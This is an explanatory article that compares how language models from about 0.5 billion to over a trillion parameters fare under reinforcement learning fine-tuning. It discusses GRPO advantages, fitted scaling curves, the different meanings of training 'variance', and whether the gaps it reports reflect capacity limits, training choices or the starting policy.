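# How model size affects the speed, stability and final performance of reinforcement learning fine-tuning

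## What is compared when models of different sizes are trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. The model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method to improve mathematical reasoning and programming, where a program can check the answer, and to fit a model's replies to human preferences, where a second model supplies the score. When researchers apply the same procedure to models of different sizes, the larger ones usually learn faster and perform better at the end of training. They also have a reputation for training more stably. Size means the number of parameters (or weights), which are the numbers that training adjusts. The models compared range from about half a billion to more than 70 billion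 parameters.

Researchers disagree about why size helps, partly over the evidence and partly because words like "faster", "stable" and "variance" can each refer to several different measurements.

### How one round of training works

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) using trillions of tokens of text. Developers often follow this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers because the model produces its own and is trained on their scores. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy.

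Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning as the same kind of update. Each moves the weights in the direction that makes a piece of text more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In pretraining and SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token, so whatever the data contain becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning the text comes from the policy itself and the coefficient depends on the reward. The update makes a rollout more likely if its coefficient is positive and less likely if it is negative. A solution that the policy never samples gets no coefficient, so training cannot reinforce it directly.

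Many experiments on model size use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each round the trainer draws a batch of tasks, samples a group of rollouts for every task, and scores them. It then turns each reward into an advantage, which serves as the coefficient for every token in that rollout:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

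An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. Two mechanisms keep each update small. The first removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set limit, typically about 20% in either direction. The second penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

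If two of eight rollouts on one maths problem are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight rollouts had failed, or all had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the group would not change the weights.

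For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one task equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average correct and average incorrect directions. The standard deviation is 0.433 in the example and peaks at 0.5 when four of eight rollouts succeed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, such as an advantage of +2.65 for a lone success among eight rollouts.

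Two models of different sizes can be trained with the same tasks, group sizes and learning rates and still get different training signals, because the signal depends on how often each model succeeds at the tasks.

### Speed and ceiling

The statement that larger models do better under reinforcement learning combines three claims: that they learn faster, train more stably and reach a higher ceiling. Learning speed is how much the score improves per unit of compute, data or updates. The ceiling is the score that a run would approach if it continued indefinitely. Both differ from the final score, which is the score when training stopped. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger models in Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, learned faster and reached better final scores.

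A large model may well learn faster than a small one per update but more slowly per unit of compute. Tan and colleagues estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model uses 14 times as much compute per token as a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

To pull speed and ceiling apart, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a saturating curve to each run:

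R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the expected success rate, after compute C, on problems held back from training. R0 is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises in the middle. The curve describes one model on one set of training data, so comparing sizes requires a separate fit for each. "Learns faster" then means a smaller Cmid or a larger B, and "higher ceiling" means a larger A. The formula has no term for stability.

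These quantities are very hard to tell apart early in training. Suppose two runs start at R0 = 0.10 with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and a Cmid of 1000, and the other has a ceiling of 0.50 and a Cmid of 600.

| Compute C | Score with A = 0.60, Cmid = 1000 | Score with A = 0.50, Cmid = 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.145 | 0.157 |
| 300 | 0.215 | 0.233 |
| 1000 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 3000 | 0.475 | 0.433 |
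| 9000 | 0.550 | 0.475 |

The run with the lower ceiling is ahead until C = 1000, but never by more than 1.8 percentage points, which is about the standard error of a single pass through 500 test questions at those scores. By C = 9000, that run is 7.5 points behind. Someone who stopped at C = 1000 would see a tie, and someone who stopped at C = 300 would probably pick the wrong run.

When C is much smaller than Cmid, the curve reduces to R0 + (A − R0)(C/Cmid)^B, so early scores determine only the ratio (A − R0)/Cmid^B. A run that approaches a high ceiling slowly can therefore have the same early curve as one that approaches a lower ceiling quickly. For example, with R0 = 0.10 and B = 1, a ceiling of 0.60 with Cmid = 1000 gives the same initial slope as a ceiling of 0.40 with Cmid = 600.

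Longer runs improve estimates of the performance ceiling, but the estimates still depend on the assumed shape of the curve. For one long run, Khatri and colleagues got a ceiling of 1.0 from a power law fitted to roughly the first half and 0.645 from a saturating curve. The run levelled off near 0.65. So a short experiment in which a small model finishes lower supports a claim about final scores at that budget, but provides little evidence about ceilings.

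### Stability and the meanings of "variance"

An unstable run may collapse, meaning that its score falls and does not recover. More often, claims about stability concern "variance", a word used for three different quantities.

Seed-to-seed spread is the standard deviation of results across repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) isolates this spread. The seed changed the order of the data and the initial values of the small set of added weights being trained, while the recipe and the benchmark stayed fixed and the model always gave its most probable answer. The spread was roughly twice the error of ±3.4 points that a benchmark of 1,000 questions implies. An error bar computed from the number of test questions would have missed this spread because it only reflects chance in which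 questions are on the test.

Within-run fluctuation is how much the score moves from step to step in one run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured it during pretraining and found that the accuracy of billion-parameter models on a science benchmark varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Benchmarks with more of this fluctuation also showed more spread between runs with different initial weights or data order. Because that correlation is across benchmarks and in pretraining, it doesn't justify treating a smooth reinforcement learning curve as evidence that a second run would reach the same score. Two runs with different seeds could both climb smoothly, one to 0.40 and the other to 0.50.

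Evaluation noise is measurement error that occurs even when the model does not change. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine fixed models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers, and found that scores on small mathematics benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points. One of these benchmarks, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so each additional correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

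*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides evaluation noise into prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise, which arises because the test contains only a sample of the equally good questions it could have used. The two variances add up to the total variance. Data noise does not appear in repeated runs on a fixed test or in a training curve, because the questions are the same every time.

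For a success rate p on n questions with one answer each, the total standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions, this is 2.2 points at a success rate of 50% and 1.0 point at 5%. A small model that solves few questions will therefore look steadier than a large model with a mid-range score, purely because its success rate is closer to zero.

Evaluation noise also affects the other two quantities. If training contributes a variance s² and one evaluation contributes e², the observed variance between seeds is s² + e²/m, where m is the number of independent evaluations averaged for each run. The size of this effect varies widely. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trained small agents that do not use language, evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for one type of network and 37% for another. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026)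 reports a training-seed spread of 0.3 points over three runs, which is hard to distinguish from zero because re-evaluating fixed checkpoints alone moved scores by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO under five random seeds and compared which problems were hard for each resulting model. The five models differed, but sampling new answers from one unchanged model reproduced about 81% of that disagreement.

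Since the share varies this much, showing that large models vary less requires measuring evaluation noise separately at each size and doing a fair number of runs. Tan and colleagues repeated each configuration three times, which is more than in many studies. Even so, if results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the estimate to about six times it.

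### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation for the gap between small and large models is a capacity limit, a bound on performance set by a model's number of parameters, whatever the training method. On this view, a small model has too few weights to carry out the solutions that a large one can. A second explanation is that the gap is an optimisation artefact, meaning that training choices such as the learning rate or numerical precision suit small models badly and better choices would shrink the gap. The third explanation is that the gap comes mainly from the starting policy, because a model that already solves a fair share of the training tasks gets many mixed groups to learn from, while a model that almost never succeeds gets few.

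The capacity explanation concerns whether a model's weights can represent a solution, while the other two concern whether training finds it. The ceiling A that a particular recipe reaches cannot exceed R*(N), the best score that any setting of N weights could produce, but it can fall short of it. A low measured ceiling therefore fits all three explanations equally well. Reaching a good policy by another route would give better evidence. If distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger one, gives the small model a higher score than reinforcement learning did, then the model had the capacity for that higher score and reinforcement learning failed to reach it.

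Researchers often infer a model's capacity from its scores alone. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues divide a model's error rate into an irreducible part, a "model-limited" part that shrinks as a power of model size, and a learnable part that falls with more data and depends on pretraining. They interpret the model-limited part as the error floor set by finite capacity. But they used the same learning rate for every size. If that rate suited small models worse, the model-limited part could include the resulting extra error, and the fit could not separate it from the effect of capacity.

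A pretraining experiment in *DeepSeekMath* has the same ambiguity. A 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 21.9% on a set of school maths problems when trained on code and then on mathematics, and 17.6% when trained on the two mixed together. The paper conjectures that the model was too small to absorb both at once. The model trained in sequence had lost much of its coding ability, scoring 12.2% on a programming test against 29.3% for the mixed one. That loss is equally consistent with too little capacity and with a training procedure that overwrites old skills while the model learns new ones.

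The Qwen2.5 models share an architecture but differ in more than size, although Tan and colleagues treat parameter count as the only variable. By their formula for compute, pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model takes 144 times as much compute as pretraining a 0.5-billion-parameter one on the same number of tokens. The larger model also starts reinforcement learning with a higher success rate. The researchers sorted the training problems by their difficulty for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the order did not suit every size equally.

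Starting success can also differ between models of the same size. Several of the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested began reinforcement learning from a version already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. They are classed as small by parameter count, although DeepSeek-R1 strongly influenced their starting policy.

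## The measured pattern from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan and colleagues used GRPO to train all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters). At each size they trained both the base model, which has had only pretraining, and the instruct model, which the developers had also tuned to follow instructions. The training set held about 50,000 mathematics problems, ordered from easy to hard, with a right-or-wrong reward for each final answer. Every size had the same learning rate (10⁻⁶), batch size (512) and limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The researchers ran each configuration three times and tested every run on 500 problems held back from the same collection.

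The final pass rate, the share of those 500 problems that a model solves in one attempt, rose with every increase in size.

| Parameters (billions) | Final pass rate, base | Final pass rate, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| 1.5 | 0.116 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.216 |
| 7 | 0.338 | 0.380 |
| 14 | 0.450 | 0.488 |
| 32 | 0.540 | 0.590 |
| 72 | 0.607 | 0.617 |

The largest gain came between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The smallest was 2.7 points, from 32 to 72 billion in the instruct series, which is not much more than the 2.2-point standard error of a single pass through 500 problems. The other gains are much larger than the variation between repeats, which had a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points at any size. The scores are for models trained "to convergence". The paper's uncertainty analysis lists somewhat higher losses, equivalent to pass rates of 0.058 for the smallest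 base model and 0.564 for the largest, but the sizes rank in the same order.

To check whether the pattern was specific to Qwen2.5, the researchers applied the same procedure to four instruct models from Meta's Llama 3 family. Pass rates again rose with size, from 0.06 at 1 billion parameters to 0.12 at 3 billion, 0.25 at 8 billion and 0.45 at 70 billion. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model reached 0.57 in the same analysis, 0.12 higher than the Llama model of nearly equal size.

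### The scaling law

Tan and colleagues summarize the training curves with a formula for the test loss L, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

Here N is the number of parameters and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning so far. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −k(N), and E(N) sets its height. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−k). The slope depends on model size:

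k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the value that k approaches as models grow, and N0 is the size at which k reaches half of that value. For the base models, one fit gives Kmax = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion. At 7 billion parameters, k is 0.135/(1 + 13.1/7) = 0.047. Since 2^(−0.047) = 0.968, doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.2%.

The table below repeats this calculation for every size. Its last column converts the cut into percentage points of pass rate, starting from each base model's final score.

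| Parameters (billions) | k | Cut in loss from doubling compute | Gain in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.014 | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.047 | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| 14 | 0.070 | 4.7% | 2.6 |
| 32 | 0.096 | 6.4% | 3.0 |
| 72 | 0.114 | 7.6% | 3.0 |

The last two columns differ on how the larger models compare. Measured by k, the 72-billion model learns 19% faster than the 32-billion one, but the two gain the same number of percentage points from another doubling. This is because k measures proportional cuts in loss, which favours models that already fail less. A model that fails 93% of the problems needs to gain 0.93 percentage points to cut its loss by 1%, whereas one that fails 39% needs only 0.39. The small models are far behind on both measures.

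For the smallest models, k is also hard to measure. Ten times as much compute should raise the 0.5-billion model's pass rate by about 1.1 points, which is roughly the standard error of one run of the test at that score. Part of that error cancels between checkpoints because they all answer the same questions.

The formula gives the slope of a model's line from its size, but there is no corresponding formula for E(N), so forecasting a new model's score requires some measurement of that model. When the researchers fitted the slope formula to the models up to 32 billion parameters, its prediction for the next size up, 72 billion, was close to the measured slope.

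The same formula fits when the number of training problems replaces compute. When the researchers held the total fixed, they could repeat a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without significantly reducing performance, but the models overfitted at 100 repetitions.

Llama 3 follows the same form of curve with different coefficients. One fit gives Kmax = 0.089 and N0 = 11.3 billion, so doubling compute cuts the 70-billion-parameter model's loss by 5.2%. The matching fit for the Qwen instruct models gives 6.9% at 72 billion. Tan and colleagues conclude from the shared form that the optimization process governs these dynamics, rather than properties specific to one architecture. But k is about a third higher for Qwen than for Llama at nearly the same size, so something other than parameter count must also affect it, and pretraining is an obvious candidate.

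### Saturation, and why 32 billion leads 72 billion early

From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a 14-fold increase in size, k rises about 9.5-fold. From 32 to 72 billion, a 2.25-fold increase, it rises by 19%. Tan and colleagues call this flattening "saturation". If the formula holds for larger models, k would be only 8% higher at 144 billion parameters than at 72 billion, and even an infinitely large model's loss would fall by only 8.9% per doubling of compute.

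The evidence for a specific limit is thin, since it depends heavily on the two largest models. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes an earlier version of the study that stopped at 14 billion parameters, and the version that Tan and colleagues published in July 2026 extends to 72 billion. Estimates of N0 for Qwen2.5 range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion, depending on the models and the fitting method. With the highest estimate, k rises by 35% between 32 and 72 billion parameters instead of 19%. The formula also assumes that a maximum exists, so Kmax is extrapolated from the curvature between sizes. Tan and colleagues say they could not check the trend beyond 72 billion.

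Larger models did better at every amount of training data. The exception came at equal compute, where the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion one early in training and fell behind later. Processing each token takes 72/32 = 2.25 times as much compute in the larger model, so if answers are equally long, the smaller one gets through 2.25 times as many problems with the same compute. With the coefficients above, that extra training lowers its loss by 7.5%, because 2.25^(−0.096) = 0.925. The 32-billion model leads as long as the larger model's loss on equal data is less than 7.5% lower.

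Extra training helps much less at the small end of the range. The 0.5-billion-parameter model can process three times as many problems as the 1.5-billion-parameter model for the same compute, but with k = 0.005 this lowers its loss by only 0.5%, while the final losses of the two models differ by 5%.

The compute figures include the passes that update the weights but exclude rollout generation. Generation adds about 2 × parameters × tokens at every size, so including it would move all the curves by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

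*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) examined the same trade-off between model size and amount of training in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. Wilhelm and Kao divided each compute budget among generating rollouts, updating the policy and scoring answers, and found that the best run depended jointly on model size and this division. They used few seeds and one model family, and do not propose a general law. Still, their result is a reason to be cautious about any ranking at equal compute, because a fixed recipe also fixes the division of each model's budget.

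### Learning speed or room to improve

Under a power law, the loss falls towards zero as compute grows, whatever the value of k. Taken literally, this means that even the 0.5-billion model would eventually solve every problem, although halving its loss would require about 200 doublings of compute, compared with about nine for the 72-billion model. The law therefore describes how quickly models improve and contains no ceiling that could differ between them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies, likewise treats k(N) as a measure of how efficiently training approaches a ceiling, and takes the ceiling itself from the separate curve of Khatri and colleagues.

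A small k does not show that a model learns slowly either. A model that quickly approaches a low performance ceiling also produces a nearly flat line, because its loss barely changes after the early part of training.

The appendix to Tan and colleagues' paper makes this ambiguity concrete. Its division of the error rate into irreducible, model-limited and learnable parts gives an S-shaped curve:

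L(N, D) = L∞ + G(N) + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D0)^β)

D is the number of training problems, L∞ the irreducible part and G(N) the model-limited floor. λ(N) is the learnable gain, the most that reinforcement learning can take off the loss at that size. D0 and β play the same roles as Cmid and B in the curve of Khatri and colleagues, with data in place of compute. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 30% of each run and got these values for the base models:

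| Parameters (billions) | Learnable gain λ | Problems needed for half the gain, D0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.073 | 5,110 |
| 7 | 0.188 | 3,726 |
| 14 | 0.252 | 4,555 |
| 32 | 0.328 | 3,576 |
| 72 | 0.308 | 5,862 |

The learnable gain more than quadruples between 3 and 32 billion parameters and then dips slightly. D0, the amount of data needed to reach half of that gain, has no clear trend, though it is highest for the largest model. On this description, larger models have more to gain and need about as much data as smaller ones to get halfway. The law in the main text instead describes the same experiments as a difference in learning efficiency.

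The two descriptions are mathematically compatible. At D = D0, the S-shaped curve has a slope on logarithmic axes of

k = (β/2) / (1 + 2F/λ)

where F is the total floor, L∞ + G(N). A high floor and a small learnable gain produce a small k even if the model reaches its halfway point quickly. As a rough check, one can use the final losses from the first table as floors, 0.818 at 3 billion parameters and 0.393 at 72 billion. If β is the same for both, it cancels, and k comes out about 6.6 times as large for the 72-billion model. The main law puts the ratio at about 4.5. Differences in floors and learnable gains could therefore account for the whole difference in k between these two sizes.

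The power law and the S-shaped model fit the data about equally well, so fit quality does not decide between them. R², the share of variation that a curve accounts for, is between 0.994 and 0.997 for the power law on Qwen2.5 and 0.995 for the S-shaped fits. The S-shaped model is also more flexible, and the researchers had to set λ and D0 from the 72-billion-parameter model's own data to extend it to that size. They describe several parts of the S-shaped model as "underdetermined", including how λ and D0 depend on size and how pretraining enters. G(N) would be a floor only for Qwen2.5 under this recipe, because small models from the later Qwen3 family scored well above their Qwen2.5 counterparts on the same problems.

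Two later papers treat straight-line fits as local approximations to a curve that eventually flattens. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to play chess and fitted straight lines because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both the straight line and the flattening curve from one theoretical model of how training shifts a policy between problem-solving strategies. How reliably their fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the training data and the type of task.

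Tan and colleagues' data are strong evidence that larger models reach higher final scores under this training recipe. The data don't show how much of the advantage comes from faster learning and how much from a higher performance ceiling.

### Conditions of the experiment and transfer to other subjects

The limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, like the shared learning rate, could affect small and large models differently, because a solution that runs past the limit gets no reward even if its reasoning is sound. All the models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, and all the training problems are mathematical.

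Tan and colleagues also kept the group size fixed. On the 7-billion-parameter models, they compared groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem. Larger groups gave a lower loss for the same number of problems. At equal compute, small groups did better when the total was low and large groups did better when it was high. They did not repeat the test at other model sizes, so it is unclear whether a 0.5-billion model, which rarely succeeds, would benefit from a different group size.

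The training transferred modestly to other mathematics tests. Loss fell on four of them, ranging from school to competition problems, and it fell most clearly for the larger models. Scores on a programming test and on graduate-level science questions hardly changed at any model size.

As training went on, the larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, logic problems in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues. The 14-billion-parameter model declined most. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on mathematics may interfere with other kinds of reasoning. But the test has only 200 puzzles, so the standard error is as high as 3.5 points, and the decline does not grow steadily with model size.

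Cheng and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. This difference between models of similar size makes it hard to attribute the zebra-puzzle result to size itself.

### Other size comparisons from 2026

Several groups have since compared different sizes of other models on other tasks. Their results are relevant to whether larger models gain more from the same training, though none of the groups tested Tan and colleagues' formula directly.

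In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models with more than 72 billion parameters. These models use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller has 104 billion parameters, of which 7.4 billion are active, and the larger has 1 trillion, of which 63 billion are active. Both started from base models and used the same training configuration. On the AIME 2024 problems, the larger model reached 89.1% after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.7% after 5,200. The larger model led by about 20 points on the 2025 problems and improved faster throughout training.

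This comparison is per step, but the larger model uses about 8.5 times as much compute per token. If answers were equally long, the larger model's run had used roughly six times as much compute by those points. Tang and colleagues conclude that the larger model has a higher ceiling, but they report final scores, not fitted ceilings. Their result extends the larger models' advantage in final scores to a trillion parameters, but it does not test whether k saturates.

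A negotiation experiment gives a similar ordering at smaller sizes. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four Gemma 4 models as sellers who bargain over a contract with several terms. The score is the seller's normalized benefit from the deal, between 0 and 1, or −0.3 if there is no deal. With the same learning rate for all sizes, training raised the score by 0.001 at 2.3 billion parameters, 0.023 at 4.5 billion, 0.063 at 12 billion and 0.078 at 31 billion.

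Tabacof and Joglekar decline to fit a scaling law to these numbers. They trained each size only once at that learning rate, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones. About half of the increase in the gain occurs between 4.5 and 12 billion parameters, where the architecture changes. The pattern also shifted when they raised the learning rate.

On a different task, the smaller of two Gemma 4 models gained more. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training both models to turn questions into database queries, with the same rewards and tools. The E4B model, the same size as the 4.5-billion model in the negotiation experiment, improved from 65.1% to 68.5%, while the 31-billion model improved from 71.7% to 73.7%. The paper suggests that the larger model had less room to improve because it started higher. That cannot be the full explanation, because the smaller model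 also removed a larger share of its errors (9.5% against 6.9%), which means it made more proportional progress by Tan and colleagues' measure of loss. The gains differ by only 1.4 points, so chance may have played a part, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models always gain more.

The effect of model size can also depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports on a method that combines existing training problems into new ones. Its benefit in mathematics grew from 3.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model to 14.3 points for a 30-billion one, with 4.8 and 6.1 points for the two sizes in between. The 30-billion model is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion active parameters, and it scored lower overall than the dense 14-billion model. The model that benefited most was therefore the largest of the four by total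 parameters but the smallest by active parameters.

The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of model size from that of pretraining. The group pretrained models on records of human games, taught them to write out candidate lines of play, and then trained them on chess puzzles with GRPO. They ran this last stage at four sizes between 20 and 680 million parameters, starting each size from several checkpoints that had seen different amounts of pretraining data, for 36 combinations in total.

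Each run's slope was the rise in puzzle score per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The amount of pretraining data predicted this slope well: the slope's correlation with the logarithm of the token count was 0.84. Adding model size improved the prediction, but size had a smaller coefficient than pretraining data. With pretraining data held equal, larger models improved only slightly faster. The slopes also shrank when strong models neared the top score on easy puzzles, so such flattening can come from the test as well as from the models.

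These chess models are tiny compared with Qwen2.5 and have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, so Shen and colleagues also tested a 1-billion-parameter model on ordinary text. They took 14 checkpoints from its pretraining on mostly mathematical material, at between 10 and 200 billion tokens. After the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher and improved faster. A formula for learning speed that depends only on N would give all 14 the same k, because they have the same number of parameters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that targeted pretraining data matter more than model size for reinforcement learning.

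## The view that small models hit a capacity limit

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, argues that a 14-billion-parameter model failed to learn to fix bugs in large codebases because it hit a capacity limit. To fix such a bug, a model has to keep a lot of code in view, trace the fault across several files, work out a repair and edit every file correctly. The model managed this only occasionally. According to this account, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, so it could not supply the missing ability.

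If reinforcement learning can only strengthen existing skills, it will fail to teach a new skill whether or not the model has the capacity for it, which makes the claim of a capacity limit harder to support. Better evidence would be small models falling short under many different training choices, or a theoretical reason why a task needs a model of a certain size. Tan and colleagues found their size-dependent error floor with a single training recipe, so their result provides neither.

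### Three sizes of travel-planning agent

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for a capacity limit in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained the Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests. A hard request might be for a week in three Texan cities for two people, with a $5,000 budget and no flights. The model reasons in writing, calls one of six tools that search a local database, reads the result and repeats this until it submits a day-by-day plan.

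A program then checks the plan against eight commonsense rules, such as not inventing hotels or repeating restaurants, and against the user's "hard constraints", such as the budget and room type. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check. Even the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 succeeds on only 11.8% of requests.

Before reinforcement learning, almost none of the small models' plans succeeded. Wu and colleagues therefore gave 5,000 synthetic requests to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 671-billion-parameter model, and kept 1,198 successful attempts, which averaged nine tool calls and 10,000 tokens. Each small model learned to imitate these attempts through SFT. It then trained with GRPO on 1,000 new requests, with eight rollouts per request, under one of four rewards:

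- The dense reward adds up five scores: the share of commonsense checks passed, the share of hard constraints met, a point for passing all the commonsense checks, a point for meeting all the hard constraints, and a point for overall success.
- The category reward drops the two shares and keeps the three all-or-nothing points.
- The success-only reward gives a single point for a plan that passes everything.
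- The staged reward starts as the dense reward, switches to the category reward and ends as the success-only reward.

The table gives the percentage of successful plans on 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense reward | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Category reward | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Success-only reward | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
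| Staged reward | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues say that larger models learned faster, trained more stably and reached higher asymptotes. They report that the gaps widened as training went on, and conclude that "fundamental capacity limits" held the small models back.

Several results support this view. The three models ranked in the same order under all four rewards. Switching rewards shifted the 1.5-billion-parameter model's result by at most 4.8 points, while the 3-billion model led it by at least 12.8 points under every reward. The dense reward gives partial credit, so the smallest model could learn from comparing two failed plans, but it still finished with about half the 7-billion model's success rate. The gap also existed after SFT, in which all three models imitated the same demonstrations, although the 1.5-billion model went through them six times and the others only four.

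### Why the final scores are not ceilings

Training lasted only about 155 updates (five passes over 1,000 requests, with 32 requests per update). If the gaps were still widening at that point, at least the larger models were still improving. Wu and colleagues did not fit curves to estimate where the runs would level off, so their "asymptotes" are final scores.

*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment on the same benchmark, suggests how much this could matter. It trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using a similar dense reward and five runs per setting. After 500 steps, the 8-billion model averaged 39.9% and the 32-billion model 42.3%. In longer runs, of 3,000 steps for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger, they peaked at 56.4% and 56.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treating the 8-billion model's score at 500 steps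 as its limit would have underestimated it by more than 16 points. Wu and colleagues' 7-billion model later reached 62.8%, so 56.9% is unlikely to be a limit for 32 billion parameters either, although the two groups used different training data and output formats. These results do not show that a 1.5-billion model could catch up with a 7-billion one.

Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion model reached 39.9% with partial credit, but collapsed to 0% in all five runs when only complete success earned a reward. Their 32-billion model averaged 44.3% on the same success-only rewards. The smaller model's collapse looks like a capacity limit, but its score with partial credit shows that it had the capacity to do better. Wu and colleagues' 1.5-billion model, less than a fifth of the size, reached 33.8% on success-only rewards. It had started at 6.9% thanks to SFT, whereas the 8-billion model had started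 at zero.

Wu and colleagues used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁶, for every model size, so their results, like those of Tan and colleagues, don't separate the effect of capacity from that of training choices. They also report no runs repeated with different seeds, so their claim about stability is based only on fluctuation within individual runs.

Under the dense reward, reinforcement learning raised the success rate more in larger models, by 26 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters, 35 at 3 billion and 43 at 7 billion. But it multiplied the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) by nearly the same factor at each size: 6.7, 6.4 and 6.9. Across all twelve reinforcement learning runs in the table, this factor lies between 5.4 and 7.2 and does not rise with model size. The 7-billion model's odds were 3.3 times the 1.5-billion model's before reinforcement learning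 and 3.4 times afterwards under the dense reward, so the gap in odds left by SFT barely changed. A capacity limit could still explain that gap, but so could differences in pretraining.

Requiring every check at once also magnifies small differences, as the results for the dense reward show.

| Measure (%) | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commonsense checks passed | 95.1 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
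| Plans that pass all commonsense checks | 71.6 | 82.5 | 87.4 |
| Single hard constraints met | 51.4 | 64.8 | 78.7 |
| Plans that meet all hard constraints | 33.4 | 47.6 | 66.5 |
| Successful plans | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |

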